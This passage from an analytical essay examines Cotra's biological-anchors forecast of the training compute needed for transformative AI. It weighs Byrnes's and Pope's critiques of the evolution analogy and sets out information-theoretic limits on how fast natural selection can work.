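Cotra based the long horizon on biology. Natural selection probably improved the ability to learn quickly over many generations, each lasting months or years, so she thought it might take about as long as one generation to tell which of two similar learners is better.

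Researchers might avoid waiting for long-term results by training a model to imitate experts, having people reward actions that usually turn out well later, or training the model on short steps of reasoning and chaining them together. Sometimes the long-term part of a task hardly matters. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota-playing system became strong with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

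### What the gaps contain

The short-horizon median is seven orders of magnitude below the long-horizon one. If researchers close that gap with human feedback and imitation, it is fair to credit the saving to their ingenuity. But the short-horizon hypothesis would also be true if a transformative model never needed the kind of learning that evolution took so long to select for. Developers would then have an easier problem than evolution did, and the gap would not be evidence of which is better at searching.

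Model size distorts the comparison in the other direction. Dividing each total by the computation in one trial shows by how much:

| | Number of trials | FLOP per trial | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution anchor | 3 × 10^29 lives of one year | 3 × 10^11 | 10^41 |
| Long horizon | 3 × 10^14 episodes of one year | 3 × 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Genome anchor | 2 × 10^9 episodes of about five years | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^33 |

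Under the long-horizon hypothesis, training appears to take only a thousand times less computation than evolution, even though it needs 10^15 times fewer trials. Each trial takes 10^12 times as much computation because the developer trains a network larger than a human brain from the first episode to the last, while evolution spent nearly all its time on worms. The count of evolution's lives is conservative, since many worms live for much less than a year.

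However, an episode is not quite the same kind of trial as a life. Gradient descent uses each episode to work out how to change every parameter, whereas an animal's life affects evolutionary search only through the offspring it leaves. The table therefore compares how much experience each process needs. It does not show that more thought by researchers could replace 10^15 animals.

An estimate of the saving makes sense only alongside a particular estimate of evolution's computation. Savings of five, ten and twenty-five orders of magnitude would reduce 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 and 10^16. The last figure is absurdly low, since a human brain performs that much computation in about ten seconds. But under the most detailed neuron model that Shulman and Bostrom considered, evolution's computation was as high as 4 × 10^51 FLOP, and a saving of twenty-five orders of magnitude would leave 4 × 10^26,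 about twenty times the estimate for training GPT-4. Forecasters who disagree about the saving may therefore still agree about how much computation AI developers need.

### Why the evolution median stayed at 10^41

The evolution anchor's median estimate assumes that researchers save no compute compared with evolution. This implies that human methods are little better than simulating natural selection from a random network of a few dozen neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt present the anchor as a soft upper bound. They argue that human methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, so 10^41 FLOP should be enough. This upper bound is much easier to accept than the claim that developers would need about 10^41 FLOP.

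Cotra did expect people to improve on evolution. Animal populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, because their size depended on how many animals a habitat could support. Natural selection also judged designs noisily, and an engineer could build cleaner tests. Cotra nevertheless left the median alone, for four reasons:

- Cotra wanted to keep the report simple and had spent the least time on this hypothesis.
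- The count of evolution's computation might be too low. Not adjusting for human advantages was, in Cotra's words, "an easy fudge" to make up for this.
- Some machine learning researchers would argue that developers need substantially more than 10^41 FLOP.
- Moving the median down by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon estimate. That seemed odd for a hypothesis on which human methods are less efficient than ordinary gradient descent.

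The last of these reasons keeps the six hypotheses in a sensible order, but it is not evidence about how well researchers search. The median of 10^41 is therefore partly a convention and does not represent Cotra's estimate of human ability.

Cotra's median assumes no saving, but the shape of the distribution allows for some. Cotra multiplied the estimate of evolution's computation by an uncertain factor with a median of one, a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a left skew. Researchers are therefore as likely to need less computation than evolution as to need more. A symmetrical bell curve of the same width would give roughly a one-in-six chance of a saving of at least five orders of magnitude, and the left skew gives more weight to very large savings than that curve does.

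At the other end of the range, the lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs while growing up, but Cotra set its median three orders of magnitude higher, at 10^27. One reason was that machines already needed far more experience than people. AlphaStar, for example, had played StarCraft for the equivalent of ten thousand lifetimes. Cotra also cited a brief comparison in which human technologies tended to be three to five orders of magnitude more expensive to manufacture than natural ones. Cotra's median estimates therefore assume that researchers will need far more computation than a child's brain uses, but no less than natural selection used.

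### Searching for something as small as a genome

The genome anchor comes closest to isolating the efficiency of the search. Both it and the evolution anchor assume that developers have to find something natural selection found, such as the ability to learn quickly, and that feedback is slow. But the genome anchor assumes that the recipe has only about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome, and that developers need a few training episodes per parameter. The implied saving is 7.5 orders of magnitude.

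Cotra read the hypothesis in two ways. The first is that researchers using the methods of 2020 could design a genome-like architecture within about two to five years. Cotra doubted this. An ordinary neural network performs between one and a hundred operations per parameter each time it processes an input. A genome-sized model as powerful as a brain would have to perform millions of operations per parameter every second, so its designers would have to specify in advance how a small set of parameters produces a huge computation. That probably requires either understanding how DNA builds a brain or inventing something equally good. Such models would need much less compute to train, and Cotra took their absence as a sign that they are hard to design. Even with the right architecture, gradient descent might be bad at finding the right parameter values.

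On the second reading, developers train an ordinary large network, and the genome only indicates how much of the training has to involve long episodes. The rest could use short episodes, which need less compute. Cotra found this reading more plausible, and it was the main reason she gave the hypothesis a weight of 10 per cent.

Cotra also thought that, if either reading were right, researchers should already have had more success with meta-learning. A mouse has about as much DNA as a person, so training a model to learn video games should require about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. At one hour-long episode per parameter, that would cost between two and three million dollars, and nobody had managed it by 2020. However, this calculation doesn't use Cotra's formula for the $200 million version. That formula gives a genome-sized model about 28 episodes per parameter and a cost of nearly $80 million.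 It is much less surprising that nobody had spent that much on learning video games, so the failure is weaker evidence against the genome anchor than Cotra suggested.

### Limits on later progress

All six medians apply to the methods of 2020. The model also lets researchers reduce the requirement after that date, at a different speed for each hypothesis and only down to a fixed limit:

| Hypothesis | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction | Time to reach the limit |
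|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude | 23 years |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 orders | 20 years |
| Genome anchor | 3 years | 3 orders | 30 years |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 orders | 20 years |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 orders | 27 years |
| Evolution anchor | 2 years | 5 orders | 33 years |

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* puts the lifetime limit at 10 per cent of the 2020 requirement, a reduction of one order of magnitude. The model itself uses a reduction of two orders of magnitude, which lowers the median from 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP.

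*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the model's inputs with predictions from a forecasting tournament and quotes the reasoning behind the different limits. If a transformative model already needs little computation, researchers have less waste to remove, so further progress should be harder. Cotra started from halving times of 13 to 16 months, measured on narrow tasks, and lengthened them because researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained. Cotra had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the forecast's other three main components.

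With the evolution anchor, the forecasts assume that researchers can't reduce the computation required below 10^36 FLOP, however long they work. Much less is physically possible, because a child's brain reaches adulthood on about 10^24 FLOP. Learning with a good enough design can therefore take a trillionth of the 10^36 FLOP limit. The limit is a guess about how close researchers will get to such a design this century.

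The limits matter more if progress is faster. Hadshar cites a 2022 estimate, based on historical data, that compute requirements halve every nine months. At that rate, the lifetime anchor would reach its limit of two orders of magnitude in five years, and the evolution anchor would reach its limit of five in about twelve and a half. After that, further discoveries by researchers would not reduce the requirements in the model.

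### How a later model inherits the numbers

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) extended the model to estimate how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He added the effects of AI on AI research, but kept the same distribution for the computation needed to train a system that can do every such task. The median of that distribution is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, five orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

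Research therefore enters Davidson's model in two places. The inherited starting requirement reflects the gains researchers had made over evolution by 2020, along with assumptions about horizons and model size. Improvements after 2020 count as software progress, which raises effective compute. If software becomes ten times better, each physical operation counts as ten. The model has equations for how research spending, diminishing returns and automation affect these later improvements, but no equation for the gains made by 2020.

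The framework also assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough in 2020, given a few years to experiment, and that new ideas only reduce that amount. It cannot represent the possibility that developers lacked an idea that no amount of computation could replace.

The starting requirement affects the speed of the transition as well as its date. Davidson expects a faster transition if the requirement is low, partly because developers would still be using a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run and could quickly use more. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Epoch used Cotra's method to set the training requirement in its GATE model. The method has remained in use even though Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

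## Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution?

A forecaster who compares AI development with evolution has to decide what counts as one trial. In the simple two-loop picture, a training run corresponds to one animal's lifetime, and researchers correspond to natural selection. Some of Cotra's hypotheses instead compare a whole training run to evolution. This choice can change an estimate by more than ten orders of magnitude, even before the forecaster considers how well researchers search.

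### Two ways to match the levels

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, objected that Cotra's genome anchor compares the wrong things. The table sets the matching he attributes to Cotra's report beside his own. (A network's weights are its parameters. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while handling an input.)

| Biology | Matching Byrnes attributes to Cotra's report | Byrnes's own matching |
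|---|---|---|
| Evolution | One training run | People revising the design between runs |
| Genome | The model's weights | The learning algorithm and hyperparameters that people choose |
| One lifetime | One episode within the run | One training run |
| An adult's synapses | Possibly the activations | The trained weights |

The genome anchor, with its genome-sized model and episodes lasting years, has the structure Byrnes describes. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also notes that the hypothesis implicitly assumes a particular structure for the training process.

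In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) objects that comparing AI training to evolution leaves out what people learn during their lives. The genome is far too small to specify the brain's synapses, so nearly everything an adult knows must come from experience. He later added that counting synapses overstates the information in them (100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing), but he thought the conclusion held even under very conservative assumptions. A trained language model also stores a great deal of knowledge in its weights, which makes them look like synapses. The counterpart of the genome is then the code that builds and trains the network.

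*The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk, describes Byrnes's view that the brain has a learning subsystem, which starts out a bit like an untrained neural network, and a steering subsystem, which guides what it learns. If evolution built the steering subsystem, then the genome also supplies something like a reward function, the rule AI developers write to score a model's behaviour during training.

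Byrnes considered whether the genome anchor could be defended by treating activations as the synapses. He doubted it, because ordinary networks have more weights than activations. The analogy would require the reverse, since a brain has over 100,000 synapses for every byte of the genome.

Cotra's other hypotheses don't all use the matching that Byrnes criticises. The lifetime anchor uses Byrnes's own matching, and the long-horizon hypothesis mixes the two. In the long-horizon hypothesis, a network with as many weights as a brain has synapses is trained on episodes about as long as a generation, which helps explain why its median is so high.

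### From one lifetime to a whole search

Byrnes's matching implies that the search takes the compute of one full training run multiplied by the number of full runs. He guessed that developers would need 10 to 100 full runs and admitted that he based the number on nothing in particular. He expected it to be small because a developer whose largest project uses all the available compute can't run a huge automated search over hyperparameters. The developer has to think, study smaller models and work out what went wrong in each run. Byrnes believed that OpenAI had trained the largest version of GPT-3 only once.

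If each run takes 10^24 FLOP, the unadjusted estimate for a human lifetime, then 10 runs take 10^25 FLOP and 100 take 10^26. Developers have already passed both figures:

| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^24 |
| Byrnes's search, 10 runs | 10^25 |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Byrnes's search, 100 runs | 10^26 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Training GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 |
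| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 |

The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI, which in September 2026 listed it as the largest known training run. *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (Bhatia, 2026) gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model. The GPT-6 Astra run alone used about ten times as much computation as the high end of Byrnes's range for the entire search.

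This doesn't refute the estimate, because the estimate assumes that each run uses a learning algorithm about as efficient as a child's, whereas the models in the table learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But if Byrnes is right, the comparison shows that computation stopped being the main obstacle some time ago and that what is missing is an idea. He gave a similar explanation for why AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks) did not exist in 2021. He said GPT-3 didn't exist in 2015 because nobody had yet invented the transformer, the architecture it uses, and he expected better learning algorithms to follow. A forecast based on computation is little help in predicting when somebody will have such an idea.

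A less efficient algorithm raises the total computation. Cotra's lifetime estimate before its final adjustment was 10^27 FLOP, close to the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Ten to a hundred runs of that size would take 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a single run would reach 10^29 FLOP in a little under three years.

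Even so, both versions are far below the evolution anchor. One reader estimated from the charts that Byrnes's matching, with Cotra's other assumptions unchanged, would give a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2035, compared with Cotra's median of about 2050. The fifteen-year difference comes from changing which part of AI development corresponds to evolution, without any new evidence about brains or computers. It also depends on a guess about the number of runs, but raising that guess from 100 to 10,000 would add only two orders of magnitude to the compute estimate.

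### Who designs the learner?

Byrnes's longer argument is about how people will develop AGI, and the low cost follows from it. He objects to a specific version of the evolution analogy with three parts, all of which must hold:

- *Outer and inner*: people write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
- *Outer as lead designer*: the search does most of the real design work, so the programmers don't understand how the inner algorithm learns.
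- *Inner as AGI*: the inner algorithm works as an AGI by itself, with the outer one switched off.

Natural selection and the human brain satisfy all three criteria. Nobody designed the brain, and a person can answer a hard question without generations of further evolution. Byrnes accepts that AGI could satisfy any two. For instance, developers might use an automated search to tune the number of layers or the step size. He wouldn't count that as evolution, because people would still have designed the system being tuned.

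The main evidence for this is that people invented, understood and programmed the well-known learning algorithms, from the convolutional networks used on images to the methods that teach programs to play games. Byrnes also argues that this should continue, because automated search is best at finding algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier fits that description, since it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture the shape and colour of every kind of truck. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to run on a supercomputer and works by fairly simple principles, such as that something seen once is likely to appear again.

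Slow trials also limit how much information a search can collect. Byrnes thought that an early AGI algorithm would need at least weeks or months to learn about the world from scratch, and perhaps more than a year. If a project completed 100 such runs and graded each on an eight-point scale, the grades would contain at most 300 bits of information, while the human genome contains about 6 billion. No search could produce something as complicated as a genome from those grades alone. Programmers can do much better because they look inside each run, form hypotheses and test them separately, but then the programmers are doing the design work instead of the search.

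An obvious objection to Byrnes's argument is that developers could train a model that already knows a lot and can also keep learning by itself. He called this the weakest link in his argument but saw two problems with the approach. A model that already understands biology has less to gain from learning how to read a biology textbook, so training might reward knowledge at the expense of learning. Developers would also have to solve the central problem twice, once in the algorithm that trains the model and again inside the model. He thought they would find it easier to leave the original learning algorithm running after release, so that the model's weights kept changing as people's synapses do.

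Byrnes adds that a learner found by blind search would run slowly. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices, so any sorting routine the search finds has to be built out of matrix multiplications, whereas a programmer would use ordinary code that suits the chip. Byrnes expected a slowdown of possibly orders of magnitude. One commenter expected much less than a factor of ten for nearly any algorithm people care about, because developers can choose an architecture that suits their hardware and let training make use of it. Neither measured the slowdown.

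### The replies

One commenter accused Byrnes of attacking a straw man and ignoring the Bitter Lesson. This is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. If that applies to learning algorithms, people should use computers to search for them instead of designing them by hand. The computer scientist Jeff Clune has proposed a research programme along these lines, in which "AI-generating algorithms" would automatically discover architectures, learning rules and training environments. The commenter also listed experiments in which computers had already found learning algorithms.

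Byrnes replied that Sutton's examples of success are themselves learning algorithms written by people. He reads the Bitter Lesson as a warning against programming in facts such as the value of a queen in chess, and considers the transformer a good example of human invention advancing the field. He also calculated that the search in one of the experiments had contributed at most 104 bits to a system that otherwise needed thousands of lines of human code. His reply answers the claim that machines have already taken over the design, but it doesn't rule out their doing so later with more computation. Byrnes himself allowed that AGI might be only a few such searches away.

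Another commenter disputed his appeal to history. Engineers don't build aircraft by automated search, but machine learning already consists of automated search on an enormous scale. Trained models had improved greatly with little change to the algorithms that trained them, and the commenter saw no reason why the next success should be different. Weak progress in meta-learning did make a fully automated route look harder to the commenter, perhaps requiring 10^33 operations instead of 10^28. Even the higher estimate is eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

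Byrnes and one commenter also disagreed about what should organise a network's large-scale layout. The commenter expected training to do it, putting vision in one place and language in another, much as evolution organised the brain. Byrnes agreed that somebody or something must make those choices, but guessed that specifying the brain's dozens or hundreds of regions would take only hundreds or a few thousand bits, which people could get from neuroscience, trial and error or a modest automated search. If the useful part of the genome is that small, the outer loop's task is easy. If it is closer to the full 6 billion bits, Byrnes's 10 to 100 runs look far too few unless ordinary training supplies most of the rest. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure how much of the genome is useful.

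### Learning without changing the weights

GPT-3, which was already in use, was the most awkward case for Byrnes. After seeing a few examples of a new task in its input, it could often do the next one correctly, although its weights stayed the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. Gradient descent produced the learning procedure during training, without anyone writing it, as natural selection produced the brain's ability to learn. One commenter therefore matched natural selection with the training algorithm and the brain with the trained model, the matching Byrnes had rejected.

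Byrnes accepted that the model was in some sense learning, but doubted that it could get very far, because activations hold much less information than weights. He compared in-context learning to making sense of a hat made of bananas, which anyone can do at once by combining what they know about hats and bananas. Learning linear algebra, by contrast, means building many new ideas on top of one another, and he thought this required changes to the synapses. The commenter answered that a model could write to an external memory instead, as people do with paper, and that developers could let it work for days between rounds of training.

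They agreed that the crux was whether a reasonably efficient AGI can do without changing its own weights after training. The limit on space that Byrnes mentioned has loosened a great deal, since GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time and later models can take in hundreds of times as many. His deeper worry was that a long list of notes is harder to use than knowledge integrated with the rest of what one knows. He has not given up that worry. The announcement *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* still treats continual learning as central and holds that today's language models are not AGI.

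Because models can learn in context, a single training run can correspond to both lifetime learning and evolution. It stores knowledge in the weights, which a child has to acquire during life, and it also finds some ways of learning, which evolution had to discover. A forecaster therefore can't count the whole run as either one, and nobody has worked out how to divide its computation between them.

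### Evolution throws the learning away

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope compared the two loops to assess whether AI would make a sudden leap in ability like the one humans made when culture took off. His answer depends on how much effort goes into each loop in evolution, which also matters for compute forecasts.

What an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry anything forward. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times over a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one small change to the species in that time. Human culture reduces this loss by letting children learn from their elders. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, culture changes about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

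AI developers put most of a project's computation into one large model and choose its settings with the help of much smaller ones. They don't start billions of learners from nothing, let each one learn for ages, make a single adjustment to the design and delete them all. Pope doubted that all the tuning for GPT-4 had used even as much computation as the final run. If he was right, the whole search for that model, including the final run, used less than twice the final run's computation, well below Byrnes's factor of ten. But this counts only one project and leaves out the earlier work that produced the transformer and everything else OpenAI started with.

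Pope concedes that developers usually train each new model from scratch. They lose less by starting over than animals do, because each generation of models uses much more computation than the last. If each model uses five times as much as the one before, all the earlier models combined use only a quarter as much as the newest, so reusing their computation perfectly would help only modestly.

Most of the 10^41 FLOP in the evolution anchor therefore comes from animals learning things that were lost when they died. This is a strong reason to doubt that developers must repeat that computation, but a weaker reason to accept any particular lower figure. The animals' lives also tested their designs, so a developer who skips the relearning still needs another way to find out which designs are good.

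### Pretraining, then reinforcement learning

Developers now train their main models in two broad stages. In pretraining, a network with random starting weights learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers adjust its weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

Byrnes's matching fits pretraining better. People wrote the learning algorithm, the network starts with no knowledge, and training fills its weights with facts and skills. Those facts and skills don't have to pass through anything as small as a genome. The fit is weakest on the amount of experience, since models read far more than people do.

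In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" because it gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports Patel's objection that evolution has to compress everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, and so comes closer than pretraining to finding a learning algorithm. (Patel's figure counts one byte per letter of DNA, while the usual figure of 750 megabytes packs four letters into each byte.) Karpathy agreed that the compression was remarkable and that DNA includes learning algorithms, but said that developers were trying to make something useful and pretraining was what they knew how to do.

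Reinforcement learning looks more like the matching that Byrnes attributes to Cotra. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning before answering, and often only the answer is rewarded. An episode then resembles a lifetime, in which many steps lead to one outcome that counts before the outer loop makes an adjustment. After models began to reason at length, one reader asked whether this had made evolution a decent analogy after all.

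Reinforcement learning corresponds in part to evolution, but two differences affect how much compute it needs. The model begins each episode with what it has already learned, whereas a newborn animal has to start learning again. Gradient descent can also make particular steps of the model's reasoning more or less likely, which natural selection cannot do with an animal's experiences. A model can therefore learn much more from a thousand episodes than a species can from a thousand lives. Counting each episode as a lifetime will overestimate how many episodes a developer needs.

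Neither matching accounts for the training text. Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, said that "we're not doing training by evolution" but by imitating people and what they have put on the internet. That text records the results of other people's learning, so its nearest counterpart in biology is culture, which the evolution anchor leaves out and the lifetime anchor assumes is already there. A child also learns from other people, but the 10^24 FLOP covers only the child's own brain. Other people did the computation that produced what the child reads and hears, and neither a child nor a language model has to repeat it.

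## Why might researchers search more efficiently than natural selection?

Biologists can list many ways that natural selection wastes effort. A programmer could avoid some of this waste by running an evolutionary algorithm with sensible settings, but avoiding the rest requires understanding the thing being designed. Forecasters can count on the savings from sensible settings even if researchers never gain much insight into how minds work.

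### Waste that a programmer could remove

Natural selection depends on how many of an animal's offspring survive, and much of that is luck. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the standard formula in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. A new mutation that raises its bearers' number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage, which is large, therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading. In the other 94 per cent of cases, the first few bearers die or leave too few offspring, and the improvement is lost. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, the same mutation recurs only about once every hundred generations, so the average wait for a copy that spreads is about 1,700 generations.

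Even then, the gene has to spread by ordinary reproduction, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*, where *s* is the gene's selective advantage. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. A programmer can skip nearly all of this by giving rival designs the same tests, scoring them more finely than "survived" or "died", and copying the best one to every machine at once.

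Animal populations, whose size depends on habitat, are also far larger than a search needs. At one mutation per 10^8 DNA letters, 10^8 animals would have, on average, one new mutation at every position in the genome each generation. Cotra's 10^21 nematodes would have 10^13 at every position. This is only an illustration, since the nematodes belong to many species and have their own mutation rate, but most of those mutations duplicate ones in other worms of the same generation. The extra animals are useful mainly when two mutations help together and neither helps alone. About 100,000 of the 10^21 nematodes would have any particular pair of new mutations.

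Much selection also has nothing to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom mention the contest between immune systems and parasites, in which each side has to keep changing just to hold its position. Selection can even work against intelligence, because a better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. A programmer can limit rewards to performance on cognitive tests, and can order the tests by difficulty so that there is always a small next step to reward. Choosing the tests takes some understanding, since a bad choice will select for something other than intelligence.

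Natural selection also keeps no record of harmful mutations, so the same ones keep appearing even if they have killed every animal that had them. It can't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. Even without human insight, a program can store its failures and learn to predict which kinds of change are worth trying.

Copying errors may handicap natural selection even more. The essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* points out that a genome with a hundred million working letters picks up about one error every time it is copied. Selection has to remove these errors as fast as they appear to keep the design from getting worse, and the essay reports that most selection pressure goes into this maintenance. Computers copy files without errors, so programmers don't have to spend effort removing them.

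Adaptations also rarely pass between animal species. Yudkowsky notes that a new snake venom doesn't help foxes. Each lineage has to evolve its own solutions, whereas a programmer can copy a component from one population of designs into another. The component is useful only if it fits, and software engineers make parts fit by agreeing in advance what each one receives and returns. Designs that evolved separately have no such agreement, so saving effort by copying components between them usually also requires some understanding of how they work.

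These savings overlap, so multiplying them together would exaggerate the total. For example, a large population partly makes up for noisy selection, because a mutation that disappears in one place soon turns up in another. A programmer who reduces the noise can therefore use a smaller population, but treating the lower noise and the smaller population as separate savings would count part of the gain twice.

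### What takes understanding

Natural selection has no foresight. Suppose gene B is useful only to animals that have gene A. While only 1 per cent of the population has A, a 5 per cent advantage from B averages 0.05 per cent across the population, and B's chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. In practice A has to become common before B can spread, and B before a third gene that depends on both. Each step takes perhaps a thousand generations. If A is useless by itself, the sequence may never start. An evolutionary algorithm has the same problem unless its programmer rewards the intermediate steps, which requires knowing what they are.

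Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. People can make one part because they plan to make another that needs it. They can change several parts together, learn from a single test, and work out which component caused a failure. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know how people do this, so the contrast shows that the ability exists but doesn't measure how many trials it saves.

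*Search versus design*, an essay on engineering methods, describes part of how human design works. Designers alternate between building something and reorganising it into pieces, each with a short, accurate description of what it does. Someone using a database, for example, only needs to know that it stores and returns rows. Later designers can then combine pieces without keeping all the details in mind. The essay contrasts search engines, which people built with billions of lines of code in a few years, with trees, which biologists have studied for centuries and still don't fully understand.

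The same essay gives the main reason for caution: nobody knows how to write by hand a program that tells cats from dogs, but gradient descent finds one easily. Researchers can use foresight only where they understand the problem. They understand the learning algorithms they write much better than the networks those algorithms produce, so foresight should reduce the search most if the remaining problem is to find a good learning algorithm and that algorithm is fairly simple. If it is an untidy collection of thousands of interacting parts, researchers may have to fall back on trial and error. Whether they can replace large trials with thought and small-scale experiments is an empirical question.

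### How much can selection learn in a generation?

Information theory offers a way to estimate the limits of natural selection. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so choosing one design out of 1,024 takes ten bits. If selection can add only a limited number of bits to a genome per generation, a design that needs more bits takes more generations.

The physicist David MacKay published a simple model of this in 1999. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) describes and criticizes it. In the model, a genome is a row of *G* positions, each either "good" or "bad", and an animal's fitness is the number of good positions. In each generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies before reproducing.

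Animals that reproduce without sex pass on their whole genome, apart from mutations. If the population doubles and then halves each generation, the best lineage can at most double its share each time. A genome that starts as one in 1,024 needs ten generations to take over, so selection supplies about one bit per generation.

Sex changes this by mixing the genomes. Take *G* = 10,000 and set every position at random. The average animal has 5,000 good settings, and the typical spread around that average (the standard deviation) is half the square root of *G*, or 50. Killing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.8 of the spread:

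**gain in the first generation = 0.8 × ½ × √10,000 = 40 good settings**

A population without sex could make that first gain too. But its animals produce near-copies of themselves, so the differences between them soon run out and further progress has to wait for new mutations. Sexual reproduction combines good settings from two parents and restores most of those differences, so selection can act on them again. The share of good settings at each position rises only slightly in the first generation, from 50 per cent to 50.4 per cent, but all 10,000 positions improve at once. By the same calculation, almost every position is good after 200 to 250 generations, whereas fixing the 5,000 bad settings at one bit per generation would take 5,000 generations.

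The gain grows with the square root of *G*. For a genome of 10^8 positions, Worden gives up to 10^4 bits per generation instead of one.

The model generously assumes that selection is free of luck, that the population is large enough that good settings don't vanish by chance, and that each setting has the same small effect whatever the others are. Worden considers the last assumption absurd. A cell breaks down food through a chain of chemical reactions, each with its own enzyme, and if one enzyme fails, the others are useless. In a brain, nerve cells have to connect to the right kinds of partner. Worden argues that fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any one term is zero.

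The zeros weaken MacKay's result more than the multiplication does. If every good setting multiplied fitness by 1.01, the animals would rank in the same order as before, the same half would die, and the calculation would come out the same. The result fails when a change is worthless or fatal without particular other changes. How fast selection works therefore depends on how many useful changes help on their own.

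### Worden's limit and a later bound

Worden published a stricter limit in 1995. He measures information by its visible effects. For example, if half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and selection makes all of them blue, the species has gained one bit. If each pair of parents has *b* offspring, the long-run gain across all traits is at most about log₂(*b*/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and a little over three for twenty. Worden says the proof is not rigorous but maintains that the limit holds with or without sexual reproduction.

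To show how slow evolution would be, Worden imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at random is about one in 10^12, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. One animal in 16 has the first stage by chance, and its descendants need about 130 generations to make up half the population. Ten stages therefore take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can't think of a way for sex to speed up the spread. However, the example assumes that the stages have to happen in order. If each stage were useful without the others, all ten could spread at the same time in a sexual population and finish in about 130 generations. The disagreement is again about whether improvements depend on one another.

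Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They define information as the difference between how evolution turns out with selection and how it would turn out by chance alone. They then compare it with a cost, *C*, which measures how unequally animals reproduce. If only the fitter half breeds, *C* is one bit. For a sexual population of *N* animals whose parents are both subject to selection:

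**information gained per generation ≤ 2 × *N* × *C***

This allows roughly *N* times as much as the early limits did, because strong selection is wasteful. Letting only the bearers of a new gene reproduce would make certain that it takes over, but would gain just one bit per unit of cost, because it controls every step of the gene's spread when only the outcome matters. A slight advantage changes the odds for each gene only a little but can gain up to *N* bits per unit of cost. Kimura's and Worden's models leave out chance, so this benefit of weak selection doesn't appear in them.

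| Limit | Most information per generation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MacKay, without sex | About 1 bit | The fitter half reproduces |
| MacKay, with sex | On the order of √*G*, or 10^4 bits for 10^8 positions | Settings have separate effects that add up |
| Worden | log₂(*b*/2), or 1 bit for four offspring per pair | Shared among all traits |
| Hledík and colleagues | 2*NC*, or 600 bits for *N* = 10^4 and *C* = 0.03 | Selection on each gene is weak |

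At 600 bits per generation, a population of 10,000 could accumulate 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, since some selection was surely strong and changing conditions would have undone some of the gains. Interactions between genes could also keep real populations far below their upper bound. Even so, the bound undermines Worden's claim that selection can achieve at most about one bit per generation. In *Precision of adaptation*, the computer scientist Chris Watkins reaches the compatible conclusion that sexual evolution can carry far more information than asexual evolution, but only if that information is spread over many positions in the genome.

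### Bits per generation and bits per trial

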